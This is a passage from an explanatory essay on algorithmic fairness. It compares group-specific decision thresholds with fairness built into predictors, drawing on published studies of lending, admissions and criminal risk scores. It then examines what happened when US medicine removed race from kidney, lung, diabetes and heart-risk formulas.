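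Wilms and Heitz tested whether a fairness-trained model behaves this way in practice. They used an in-processing method by Liu and Vicente to predict who earns more than $50,000 in US census data. The method trains a series of models that trade accuracy against the gap in selection rates, and none of them uses group membership as an input. Wilms and Heitz compared these models with an ordinary logistic regression followed by group-specific thresholds. They trained on 5,000 people and tested on 40,222.

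At their most accurate, both approaches selected people with a probability above about 50% in either group. When the groups' selection rates had to be within five percentage points of each other, the best thresholds moved down for one group and up for the other. Liu and Vicente's model made the same shift, presumably because other characteristics in the data correlate with group membership. Its chance of selecting someone rose gradually around the threshold rather than all at once.

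The ordinary regression with thresholds was more accurate at every level of fairness. Access to group membership cannot fully explain this advantage, because it held even at the most accurate end, where the ideal threshold is the same for both groups. Wilms and Heitz call the resemblance between the two sets of rules anecdotal because it comes from one method and one dataset.

The theorem shows that building fairness into the model (in-processing) cannot beat applying group-specific thresholds to accurate probabilities. It does not show that in-processing must do worse, and it covers only one fairness score at a time, so it does not apply to equalized odds.

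### When the best rule rejects the best candidates

In the theorem, a threshold can also be an *upper* limit, with the decision-maker selecting people below it. This can happen under predictive parity, Northpointe's criterion, which in lending requires borrowers in every group to repay equally often. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) derives the most profitable rule that satisfies predictive parity.

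Suppose a bank settles on a target repayment rate at which lending is profitable. The average profit per loan is then fixed, so the bank wants to make as many loans as it can. If the target is above a group's base rate, the bank starts with the safest applicants and works down until the average repayment rate falls to the target. If the target is below the base rate, lending to the whole group would put the repayment rate above the target, so the bank has to refuse some applicants. It loses the fewest loans by refusing those most likely to repay.

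In one of their simulations, a repaid loan earns 7 and a default costs 3, so without a constraint the bank lends to anyone with more than a 30% chance of repaying. The base repayment rate is 39% in a large group and 60% in a group one-tenth its size. Under the single threshold, 51% of borrowers in the large group and 63% in the small group repay. Predictive parity requires these two rates to be equal, and the bank does best when both are 56%. To get there, it lends to members of the large group whose chance of repaying is above 37% and to members of the small group whose chance is *below* 84%, so it refuses the small group's safest applicants while lending to its riskiest.

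An ordinary threshold cannot bring the small group's repayment rate below its base rate of 60%. To match that rate with ordinary thresholds, the bank would have to raise the large group's threshold to about 44% and give up many profitable loans. When Baumann and colleagues made the two groups equal in size, raising the large group's threshold became the better option.

Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, give a condition that rules out upper limits. The borrowers whom the bank would choose from each group without any constraint must repay at least as often as the average member of every other group. The simulated bank fails this test because the borrowers it would choose from one group repay 51% of the time, below another group's average of 60%. A selective college or a cautious lender will usually pass. Zeng and colleagues' proposed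 procedure trains an ordinary predictor and checks the condition. If the condition holds, the procedure sets group-specific thresholds, and if not, they recommend a different fairness criterion.

The bank in the simulation still has no reason to change its predictor. Hardt and colleagues' general result covers predictive parity, so the bank needs only the most accurate score and the applicant's group. It needs the score to identify the applicants most likely to repay and refuse them, whereas the 2018 planner takes the best candidates from each group. No set of non-negative welfare weights would lead a planner to prefer a group's worst candidates to its best.

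The criterion seems to be at fault. Repayment rates can differ between groups that face the same standard, as they did under the single threshold of 30%, because one group has more members far above it. Unequal rates are therefore weak evidence of unequal treatment. Baumann and Heitz (2022), in *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making*, suggest choosing a criterion by asking what benefit is at stake and what, if anything, justifies giving some people more of it. Requiring equal success rates among those selected makes sense if the outcome is the benefit and the decision determines who deserves it. For a loan applicant, the benefit is surely the loan, and the likely justification for an unequal share is whether the person would repay. On that view, equal error rates are the more suitable criterion.

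Predictive parity can also hurt the group it is meant to protect even when the detention rule has no upper limit on risk. Using ProPublica's data, Baumann and colleagues considered a court for which releasing a reoffender is ten times as bad as detaining someone who would not reoffend. With no constraint, the court detains everybody with a risk above 15%. Under predictive parity, it does best by detaining white defendants above 27% and all other defendants above 5%.

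Other fairness constraints can produce upper limits too. Favier and Calders (2024), in *Cherry on the Cake*, prove that a wide range of them can force the best rule to "cherry-pick", selecting a weaker candidate over a stronger one from the same group. In Wilms and Heitz's drug example, the aim is to equalize the average benefit of treatment, which sounds more reasonable than predictive parity. The average probability of disease is 45% in one simulated group and about 63% in the other, so the second group gains more from the drug. As the hospital narrows the gap, it treats more people in the second group whom the drug will probably harm, until it treats everyone. After that, it withholds the drug from the patients most likely to need it. The hospital loses 1 by leaving out a patient who is certain to have the disease, and the group's total benefit falls by 1. It would lose 2 to get the same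 reduction by leaving out patients with a 60% probability of disease.

Philosophers call this *levelling down*. The gap closes because one group loses, even if nobody gains. A hospital that aimed to raise the average benefit in the worse-off group would have no reason to level down, and Wilms and Heitz's theorem covers that aim too.

Keeping the predictor separate from the decision rule makes such cases easier to catch. Anyone who reads the rule can see an instruction to refuse applicants above 84%. The same preference built into a model may go unnoticed, and Favier and Calders warn that practitioners can end up with a cherry-picking model without realizing it. A regulator who can see the rule can ban upper limits. The simulated bank would then have to meet predictive parity by raising the large group's threshold from 37% to about 44%.

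## What is lost when fairness is built into the model?

Designers can build fairness into a predictor by withholding people's group membership from it, removing data that correlate with group membership, penalizing unfairness during training, or forcing the groups' scores to have the same distribution. Each method can discard information that a decision-maker needs, even one who wants to favor the disadvantaged group. The size of the loss varies widely, and some researchers have found almost none.

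### Hiding the group

As in the example of the college with 60 places, a group-blind predictor can only average over the groups. Suppose a share q of the people with certain characteristics belong to one group and the rest to another, and the two groups' true probabilities differ by Δ. Averaging then raises the mean squared error for these people by

q(1 − q) · Δ².

The loss is zero if the group adds no predictive information beyond the other characteristics (Δ = 0) or if those characteristics already reveal the group (q is 0 or 1). Among the college's test-strong applicants, q was 1/4 and Δ was 0.3, so the squared error rose from 0.183 to 0.199. Although this increase was small, the blind predictor ranked group B's applicants in the wrong order.

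Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that popular definitions of fairness can harm the groups that designers want to protect. One of their examples is the COMPAS risk score, which ignores sex as well as race. In Broward County, about 55% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with 65% of men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, so a court that uses one cut-off for everybody holds women to a stricter standard. By taking sex into account, the court could detain fewer people, particularly women, with no loss of public safety.

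The loss from blinding is sometimes small. When Corbett-Davies and colleagues predicted which of about 50,000 hospital patients would have high medical costs, a model that did not use race was already calibrated for both Black and white patients. They also accept that blind models may be worth the loss where they win public trust.

But blinding does not equalize error rates. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (Reich, 2021) used American survey data to predict who would pay their rent, mortgage and utilities in every month of 2014, based only on assets, debt and income. Among people who did pay, those with no more than a high-school education were less likely than the better educated to be classified as creditworthy, whatever the cut-off. Because the predictor is uncertain, it pulls each person's estimate toward the average for people with similar finances, and less educated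 people more often have finances associated with missed payments.

According to Reich, a lender has only two ways to make qualified members of both groups equally likely to get a loan. It can give the group with the lower repayment rate a larger share of the loans than its share of good borrowers, or it can predict that group's outcomes more accurately. Reich recommends collecting more data about the disadvantaged group, which adds information instead of hiding it.

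### Removing what correlates with the group

A designer who hides group membership from the model may also remove variables that reveal it, such as a postcode or a test score. Removing a variable makes the model less accurate whenever that variable also predicts the outcome, and the variables that explain a group's disadvantage usually do.

*Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (2020) models a selective college that has less precise information about applicants from group B than about those from group A, though the two groups are equally skilled. The college admits too few students from B because imprecise estimates stay close to the average and seldom reach the top. If everyone can take the admissions test, dropping it can reduce both fairness and the academic merit of the class. The better argument for dropping the test is that some applicants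 cannot take it.

*Counterfactual fairness* is stricter still. It requires that an applicant would have had the same chance of admission had they belonged to another group, even after counting everything else that would have changed as a result, such as their schooling and therefore their test scores. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that a college that sees only race and test scores can usually meet this requirement only by admitting applicants by lottery.

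1. Find the applicants with the highest chance of admission. Suppose it is 40%, and that they belong to group A.
2. As members of group B, they would have had a range of test scores. Counterfactual fairness requires that their average chance over that range also be 40%.
3. Nobody's chance is above 40%, so everyone in that range must have a chance of exactly 40%.
4. If the range covers every possible score, all of group B has a 40% chance. Every other member of A must match the average of their counterparts in B, so their chance is 40% too.

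If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could select by age but still not by test score. The proof fails if belonging to B rather than A would lower everyone's score by the same amount, because the college could then again use group-specific thresholds, with B's set lower by that amount.

### Favoring people who resemble the group

Some designers use group membership when training a model, to make its selections even-handed, but withhold it when the model makes predictions, so that no decision formally depends on anyone's group. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018) show in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that such a model can help a group only through characteristics that correlate with membership.

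One simulated example involves a firm that has always hired on work experience. In the data, women have less experience than men on average, and longer hair. When a model without access to gender is trained to select men and women at similar rates, it favors applicants with long hair, even though hair length has nothing to do with the job.

Suppose 80 of 100 female applicants and 10 of 100 male applicants have long hair. A model that gives credit for long hair helps those 80 women and 10 men, and ranks the 20 short-haired women below long-haired applicants with less experience. A lower threshold for women would have helped all 100 women and kept them in order of experience. Overall selection rates for men and women can be equal under both approaches, so comparing them does not reveal the reordering.

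### Penalizing unfairness in training

The usual form of in-processing adds a penalty to the quantity that the training minimizes:

(1 − λ) · prediction loss + λ · unfairness,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on fairness. Finocchiaro (2024), in *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers*, works out when such a penalty changes what the model is estimating. *Property elicitation* is the study of which quantity a given loss leads a model to report. Minimizing squared error leads it to report the expected value, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability. Minimizing the number of wrong labels leads it to report whichever outcome is more likely.

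Finocchiaro proves that, under some technical conditions, a penalty leaves this quantity unchanged for all populations only if minimizing the penalty alone would produce the same quantity. Penalties on gaps in selection rates, true positive rates or false positive rates do not meet this requirement.

An example with two people, Ana and Ben, one from each group, shows the effect. Ana has a 30% chance of the outcome, and Ben has either an 80% or a 60% chance. Let λ be 0.2, and let the unfairness be 1 if only one of them gets the positive label and 0 otherwise. The table gives the quantity to be minimized.

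| Labels | Ben's chance is 80% | Ben's chance is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Only Ben positive | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Both negative | 0.44 | 0.36 |

Without the penalty, the best choice in both columns would be to label only Ben positive. With the penalty, Ana is labeled positive in one column and negative in the other, although nothing about Ana has changed, so the label no longer describes Ana's own prospects.

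Finocchiaro's theorem covers models that choose from a finite set of labels, but a short calculation gives a similar result for probabilities. Take two groups of equal size whose average probabilities differ by D. Minimize the mean squared error plus μ times the squared gap between the groups' average scores. The best group-aware predictor lowers every score in the higher group by c and raises every score in the other by c. This adds c² to the squared error and leaves a gap of D − 2c, so the designer minimizes c² + μ(D − 2c)², which gives

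c = 2μD / (1 + 4μ).

If D is 12 percentage points and μ is 0.5, c is 4 points. Two people who each have a 60% chance of repaying now get scores of 56% and 64%. A bank that knows c can undo the shift, but a bank that doesn't know it will misjudge the expected profit on every loan. A group-blind model cannot make this uniform shift and has to adjust scores using correlates such as hair length.

Some penalties do not change what the model estimates, such as those for violating *multicalibration* (calibration within many overlapping groups) or for exceeding a limit on the average loss in each group. Both encourage accuracy within groups, and Finocchiaro notes that they can still be useful because real models are too simple to fit everyone well. The 2018 thesis gives no reason to object to them.

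### Forcing equal score distributions

A designer who wants demographic parity at every cut-off can replace each person's probability with their rank within their own group. This preserves the order within each group, but nobody can tell from the ranks how a person at the 75th percentile of one group compares with someone at the 75th percentile of the other.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the risk of diabetes for about 15,000 American adults. Under a recommendation to test everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, doctors would test 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. To test 75% of each group, they would have to use a threshold of 2.2% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. An Asian patient with a 2% risk would then miss a worthwhile test, and a white patient with a 1.2% risk would have a needless one.

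This is a form of levelling down, because the gap in testing closes while members of both groups get worse care. There are enough tests for everyone, so the Asian patient's loss doesn't help anyone else get tested.

### Policies that nobody would prefer

College places and loans are scarcer than blood tests, and people disagree about who should get them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues therefore ask whether a fairness criterion leads to a policy that is *strongly Pareto dominated*, meaning that there is a single feasible alternative everyone prefers, however they weigh the competing goals.

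They simulated a college with one million applicants and places for a quarter of them. A third of the applicants belong to a group that has had fewer educational opportunities. If admitted, an applicant with the average preparation for that group has a 50% chance of graduating, compared with 73% for an applicant with the average preparation for the other group. The admissions committee sees only race and a test score. Its members all want to admit better-prepared students, measured by expected graduations, and more students from the disadvantaged group, but they disagree about how to balance the two goals.

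The researchers tested five fairness criteria that refer to cause and effect, including counterfactual fairness and a causal version of equalized odds. For every policy that each criterion permitted, the committee could have expected more graduates and admitted more disadvantaged students by ignoring the criterion.

The paper shows these results only as a chart, but the lottery's result is easy to check by hand. The lottery gives the disadvantaged group a third of the 250,000 places, or about 83,000. If the college instead admits the top quarter of each group by test score, the disadvantaged group gets the same number of places and more students graduate. The college can then move a few more places to that group and still have more graduates than under the lottery.

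The general theorem follows from comparing the number of conditions with the number of thresholds. With two groups, any policy that is not dominated consists of two thresholds, one for each group. The number of places and a requirement of equal true positive rates together fix both thresholds. Equal false positive rates would be a third condition, with no threshold left to adjust. Equalized odds therefore leads to a dominated policy in almost every population. Demographic parity need not, because it adds only one condition to the limit on places. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) had already proved similar results for the causal criteria in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*.

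A hospital example supplies the numbers that the college chart lacks. About 1,000 of the 50,000 patients could join a program for people with complex needs, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues compared two ways of choosing them. (The data are a synthetic copy of real records.)

| Rule | High-cost patients enrolled | Black patients enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Enroll those most likely to have high costs | 758 | 205 |
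| Equalize false negative rates | 747 | 113 |

Black patients were more likely to have high costs, so a larger share of their high-cost patients was enrolled under the unconstrained rule. Equalizing these shares meant raising the threshold for Black patients. Among women aged 25 to 34, the pattern was reversed, and the same criterion increased Black enrollment. Cost is also a poor measure of medical need, which affects both rows.

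These results count against the fairness criteria whether a designer imposes them on the predictor or on the decision. A court that reaches equalized odds by adjusting thresholds, as Hardt and colleagues suggest, still has a dominated policy. The results also depend on which goals the simulated committee represents. No member values equal error rates for their own sake, and someone who does might prefer a policy that every member rejects.

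They also do not rule out every formal criterion. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms* (2023) uses the same college model and compares each group's graduation rate under the college's policy with what the rate would be if the college did not exist. Many Pareto-optimal policies satisfy the resulting criterion, so the committee can adopt it without giving up graduates or diversity.

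### A comparison of 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether elaborate fairness methods do better in practice than thresholds on an ordinary score. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, using four standard learning algorithms and 16 combinations of these with pre- or in-processing. Five of the datasets came from a US Census survey, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each, and were used to predict outcomes such as income, employment and health insurance. The study used equalized odds as its fairness criterion, across four racial groups in most tests.

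Earlier comparisons often put post-processing at a disadvantage. Researchers compared a fairness method built on a strong model with thresholds applied to a weaker one. They also compared methods that only narrowed the gap with thresholds that closed it completely, which reduces accuracy more. Cruz and Hardt addressed both problems with a step they call *unprocessing*.

1. Take every trained model, including those trained for fairness, and choose the group-specific thresholds that make its decisions as accurate as possible, with no regard to fairness.
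2. Pick the model that is then the most accurate.
3. Reset the thresholds of that one model to get the highest accuracy at each permitted gap in error rates, starting from zero.
4. Compare the results with all 1,000 models trained on the same dataset, using data held back from training.

On every dataset and at every level of fairness, the single model with adjusted thresholds matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error. This agrees with Hardt and colleagues' general result and suggests that good models of such data estimate the true probabilities closely enough for that result to apply.

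On three of the five census datasets, however, the most accurate model in step 2 came from a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some of these methods benefit from much more computing time, and cite other work in which fairness constraints helped models cope with mislabelled data. This result is consistent with the 2018 thesis, because step 2 selects for accuracy alone. But a designer who refused on principle to try fairness methods would have missed the most accurate model on those three datasets.

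The comparison covers tabular data, not images or text, and assumes that the decision-maker may use group membership. It measures only overall accuracy and the largest gap in error rates between groups. Strict equalized odds usually requires randomizing some decisions, but in one of Cruz and Hardt's examples, allowing a gap of five percentage points made randomization unnecessary.

### Evidence that fairness costs little

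Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied programs with limited places in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. They found that they could make true positive rates much more equal across groups with almost no loss of accuracy. Their method left the scores alone and adjusted how many people to select from each group. This is good evidence that decisions can be made fairer without losing much accuracy, but not that designers should change the predictor to do so.

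*FADE* (Mishler and Kennedy, 2021) changes the predictor. Its method combines existing and newly trained models into a weighted average, and chooses the weights to limit prediction error and unfairness. Mishler and Kennedy report that the method can sometimes minimize several kinds of unfairness at once with little effect on accuracy, and that it made COMPAS more accurate and substantially fairer.

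The improvement on COMPAS shows that COMPAS was not the best available predictor, but not that a designer who already has a good predictor can add fairness without a loss. Cruz and Hardt's warning about unequal base models applies here, and they left COMPAS out of their tests because of serious problems with the data.

A stronger argument for considering fairness when choosing a model is that many models can be almost equally accurate yet treat groups differently, which researchers call *model multiplicity*. Cruz and Hardt trained each method 50 times with different settings, partly because earlier work had found that the settings alone can greatly change a model's fairness. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) searches among all models that meet an accuracy target for the one with the smallest disparity. Rambachan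 also co-wrote the equity irrelevance result, which concerns a planner who already has the best possible estimates and so does not have to choose among models.

If two models are equally good, picking the one with the smaller disparity loses nothing. But overall accuracy is a crude test of whether they are equally good. If a minority makes up 5% of the population, a model could be ten percentage points less accurate for that minority and lose only half a point overall. A study that reports a negligible loss of accuracy may therefore have missed a large loss for the people the fairness adjustment was supposed to help.

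The size of the disparity can also mislead. A model that is wrong about 10% of one group and 15% of another has a five-point gap, but it is better for both groups than a model with no gap that is wrong about 16% of each. Reporting each group's error rate separately would expose both problems, though it would not reveal the short-haired women who lost their places to others in the same group.

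## What happened when medicine took race out of its formulas?

Medicine is the clearest real case of people changing a predictor for the sake of fairness. Many clinical formulas in the United States used a patient's race as an input, and in recent years hospitals and medical societies have been removing it. The Children's Hospital Association's *Eliminating Race-Based Medicine* (2024) describes a Philadelphia-area coalition that set out to remove race from 15 common tools. A brief from the health policy organization KFF, *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), reports that a growing number of specialties have also moved to remove race. The best-documented change is to the formula for kidney function.

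### The kidney equation

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood, in milliliters per minute, adjusted for body size. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease when it stays below 60. An American adult who is not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their GFR falls to 20.

To measure GFR directly, a clinic has to give the patient a substance and track how fast the kidneys clear it. Laboratories usually estimate it instead from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. In earlier studies, Black participants had more creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured GFR. An equation that researchers published in 2009, and that guidelines later recommended, therefore raised the estimate for Black patients by 15.9%. For anyone whose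 creatinine is above the normal range, it was

141 × (creatinine/κ)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black),

where κ is 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women. A 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.5 mg/dl would have an estimated GFR of 20.6 if he was Black and 17.8 if he was not. Laboratory reports typically printed both numbers, as a kidney specialist told the medical news site HCPLive. With the same blood test, the Black patient would have to wait for his kidneys to get worse before he could start accumulating time.

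Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, compared two ways of removing race. Some hospitals had simply dropped the multiplier, which gives both men 17.8. The researchers also ran the original regression again, on the same 8,254 people, without race as a variable. All the other numbers then shifted slightly:

142 × (creatinine/κ)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female).

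The refitted equation gives both men 19.2. A task force of two national kidney organizations recommended that every American laboratory adopt it immediately. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, the task force had weighed accuracy, practical matters and patients' concerns.

### Accuracy before and after

Inker and colleagues tested the equations on 4,050 other people whose GFR had been measured directly, 579 of them Black. The table shows the median error, with a plus sign where the estimate was too high, and the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value.

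| Equation | Error, Black participants | Error, others | Within 30%, Black participants | Within 30%, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | +3.7 | +0.5 | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| 2009, multiplier dropped | −7.1 | +0.5 | 86.4% | 89.5% |
| 2021, refitted | −3.6 | +3.9 | 87.2% | 86.5% |

The refitted equation was about as accurate as the old one for Black participants, but it erred in the opposite direction, and it was less accurate for everybody else. The gap between the two groups' errors more than doubled, from 3.2 to about 7.6. Inker and colleagues also varied the share of Black people in the fitting data. This changed each group's error but not the gap, as expected of an equation that averages over the groups.

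The 2009 equation was not the best possible predictor either, because its multiplier was too large for the people in the new sample. Interpolating between the first two rows suggests that a multiplier of roughly 1.1 would have removed most of the gap. Accuracy alone would have been a reason to shrink the adjustment, but not to drop it.

Inker and colleagues projected that the change of equation would raise the number of Black adults classified as having chronic kidney disease from 4.56 million to 5.18 million, and lower the number of non-Black adults from 25.17 million to 22.02 million. The number of non-Black adults with a GFR below 30, which indicates severe kidney disease, would fall from 1.10 million to 0.81 million.

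A lower estimate can lead to earlier diagnosis and treatment, but it can also lead doctors to diagnose disease that isn't there or to withhold drugs that are unsafe for people with weak kidneys. A higher estimate carries the reverse risks.

### Giving back waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American transplant system, banned formulas with a race variable in July 2022 (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*). The ban helped future patients but didn't correct the late start dates of those already on the waiting list. Under a second policy, in force since January 2023, hospitals had to search the records of their Black candidates for old test results that would have qualified them sooner without the race adjustment. OPTN then backdated the waiting time of candidates who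 had such results (OPTN, *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*).

In the first six months, 506 candidates with corrected waiting times received a kidney, according to UNOS's *Median of 1.7 years of waiting time awarded to Black kidney candidates*. HealthDay summarizes a later study of 181,314 candidates by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues. By June 2025, 21,119 people had gained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time and an average of about 2.4. The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. The study compared rates before and after the policy, so other changes in the transplant system may account for some of the increase.

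The network no longer allows race in the formula, but it used race to decide who should get the credit. In the 2018 thesis's terms, the correction was a group-specific decision rule.

### Lung function

Lung tests raise a different problem, because the formula predicts what a healthy person would score. A patient blows into a spirometer, which records how much air they can force out in one second and in one full breath. Doctors compare the result with a predicted normal value for someone of the same age, sex and height. The equations in general use from 2012 also used race and predicted lower normal values for Black people, so a weak result could look normal. In 2022 an international group published race-neutral equations, which are in effect a weighted average over the groups, and the American Thoracic Society recommended them the next year.

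Suppose a Black veteran can force out 2.3 liters of air in one second, and the normal value is 3.0 liters under the old equation and 3.4 under the new one. The veteran's lungs haven't changed, but the result falls from 77% of normal to 68%. Under the American standard for firefighters, a result below 70% can disqualify an applicant. Under the rules for veterans' benefits, the new result raises the disability rating from 10% to 30%, which may bring a larger payment.

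Researchers estimated the national effects in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024. If everyone switched to the new equations:

- The number of Black Americans with signs of non-obstructive lung impairment, such as stiff or small lungs, would rise by 2.34 million (141%). The number of white Americans would fall by 5.37 million (69%).
- Eligibility for jobs such as firefighting would change for 2.28 million people.
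- Black veterans would receive over $1 billion more a year in disability payments, and white veterans $0.5 billion less.

The Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned these estimates, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*.

The same researchers found that both sets of equations predicted symptoms, new disease and death almost equally well. In pairs where only one person had the bad outcome, they calculated how often each set gave that person the worse rating. The rates differed by about one percentage point at most. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* found that adjusting for race did not help explain breathlessness or damage visible on lung scans.

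A race-specific equation may predict the readings of healthy Black people more accurately without detecting disease any better. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*, which covers cases from the veterans' health system, suggests that pollution in childhood and poor nutrition are more plausible explanations for group differences in lung function than innate traits. If so, comparing Black patients only with other Black people treats some of the damage as normal. The 2018 thesis does not justify such an adjustment, because it requires accurate predictions of the outcome that matters.

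The new equations still changed who gets jobs and benefits, because the agencies' cut-offs of 70% and 80% did not change. With two equally good predictors, an agency could have adopted either and then reconsidered its cut-offs.

### Diabetes screening

Removing race from diabetes risk models makes their predictions worse. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) estimated the risk of type 2 diabetes from the records of about 18,000 American adults. One model used age and body mass index, and another also used race and ethnicity. The race-blind model underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients.

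Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe two hypothetical patients whom the race-blind model puts on the wrong side of the 1.5% cut-off for screening:

| | Race-blind estimate | Actual rate for similar patients |
|---|---|---|
| Asian, aged 30, body mass index 21.5 | 1.15% | Close to 2% |
| White, aged 40, body mass index 20.5 | 1.9% | 1.3% |

About 14% of Asian patients would miss a worthwhile test in this way, and about 9% of white patients would have a needless one.

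These errors sound serious, but most of them cost little. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, put a value on them. They assume that a test costs one unit, including the patient's time, and that finding a case is worth 70. Screening somebody with risk p is then worth

70p − 1.

If a unit is worth $100, the Asian patient above loses about $40 by missing the test, and the white patient loses about $9 by having it. Patients with a risk of 1/70 (1.4%) would neither gain nor lose from the test, and most patients for whom the two models' recommendations differ are close to that risk. The two models agree for 84% of Asian, 93% of white, 96% of Hispanic and 97% of Black patients.

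Using race is worth about $1.50 per person on average: nearly $8 per Asian patient, $1.60 per white patient and about 5 cents per Hispanic or Black patient. Small prediction errors cause little loss because they put few people on the wrong side of the cut-off, and those people are close to it. Halving the error therefore cuts the loss to roughly a quarter.

### Heart disease and cancer

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, repeated the exercise for three other diseases. They made race-blind versions of established models that use race by averaging each patient's predictions over the racial groups. In the table, one unit of benefit is the value of treating or screening one person who has the disease.

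| Disease and decision | Patients with the same decision either way | Benefit of race-blind model, per 10,000 people | Extra benefit from using race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, statins | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer, preventive drugs | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer, CT scan | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

If the race-aware models are correct, the gain is about 0.5% for heart disease, 1% for lung cancer and 4% for breast cancer. If those models exaggerate the differences between groups, the true gain is even smaller. It would be larger if some groups benefit more than others from early treatment.

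The result also depends on having enough treatment for everyone who would benefit. If a health system could give statins only to the 25% of people at highest risk, the cut-off would rise from 7.5% to 12%. People near the new cut-off would all benefit substantially from treatment, so choosing the wrong ones would lose more benefit. Coots and colleagues estimate that using race would then add about 80 units per 10,000 Black patients, a 15% increase over the baseline of 533.

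The 2018 theorem concerns a fixed number of places, where accuracy matters most. Kidneys for transplant fit that case better than statins because they are scarcer. But leaving out race moved Black patients up the transplant list, whereas a race-blind model of heart disease underestimates their risk and would give them lower priority for treatment. Removing race from every formula therefore does not consistently help Black patients.

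### Why remove race anyway?

One common reason for removing race is that it is too crude a category for medicine. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* describes it as a social and political classification that corresponds poorly to genetic ancestry. The 2009 kidney equation had only two categories, Black and non-Black, and it was unclear which applied to someone with one Black parent. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), an internal medicine doctor recalls having to guess or ask a patient's race at the end of a visit because a heart-risk calculator required it.

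A crude category like race can still improve predictions on average, as it does for diabetes, but its crudeness is a reason to look for something more precise. The American Heart Association's newer risk equations drop race and can include kidney disease, blood sugar and neighborhood deprivation, while Singapore's equations keep ethnicity, according to *Race and Ethnicity in Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Multiethnic Populations*.

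Critics also distrust the adjustments because of their origins. Researchers explained the kidney multiplier by assuming that Black people have more muscle, without measuring each patient's muscle. According to *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, racist ideas about Black inferiority motivated the invention of the spirometer. These origins don't prove the adjustments wrong, but they are a good reason to test them. When researchers did, they found that the kidney multiplier was too large and that the lung adjustment did not help predict disease.

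The last reason is trust. Patients who learn that a formula treats them differently by race may avoid doctors, and doctors who use such formulas may come to believe that races differ by nature. Coots and colleagues accept that these harms could outweigh the modest benefit of better diabetes predictions. The economists' framework can account for this. Their theorem assumes that using extra information does no harm, so where it reduces trust, a planner could weigh that loss against the benefit of including race, which is $1.50 per person in diabetes screening. However, Coots and colleagues do not estimate how much trust a race-based formula loses.

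Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also mention people who think it is inherently wrong to judge a patient by group membership, a view that data on harms and benefits cannot refute.

### Moving the cut-off instead

Someone who accepts the 2018 thesis would keep the most accurate kidney estimate and, if Black patients ought to reach the transplant list sooner, change the cut-off for listing. Under the 2009 equation, dropping the multiplier and keeping the cut-off at 20 would select the same people as keeping the multiplier and raising the cut-off for Black patients to 23.2.

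Using one cut-off on the 2021 equation is also much like using a separate cut-off for each racial group on the old one. For a 60-year-old man, a cut-off of 20 on the new equation is equivalent to about 21.5 on the old one if he is Black and 18.6 if he is not. Among people of the same age and sex, both equations rank patients within each group in the same order, because only creatinine distinguishes them. The reform therefore caused little of the reordering that is a drawback of other race-blind predictors.

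Separate cut-offs are useful because doctors use the same estimate for many purposes. A hospital may want to list Black patients earlier for a transplant without also giving them the wrong dose of a drug. It can do this by keeping the estimate accurate and setting a cut-off for each decision, whereas lowering the estimate would change every decision that uses it.

But group-specific cut-offs would address only the complaint that Black patients reached the transplant list too late, so they would not satisfy most of the people who wanted race removed. Someone would still have to decide which patients count as Black, and patients might distrust a racial cut-off as much as a racial multiplier.

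### A second blood test

Better measurement can make the choice less important. Cystatin C is a protein that, like creatinine, builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly, but its level does not differ by race the way creatinine's does. Inker and colleagues fitted an equation that uses both substances but not race. Its median error was −0.1 for Black participants and +2.9 for others, and about 91% of estimates in each group were within 30% of the measured value.

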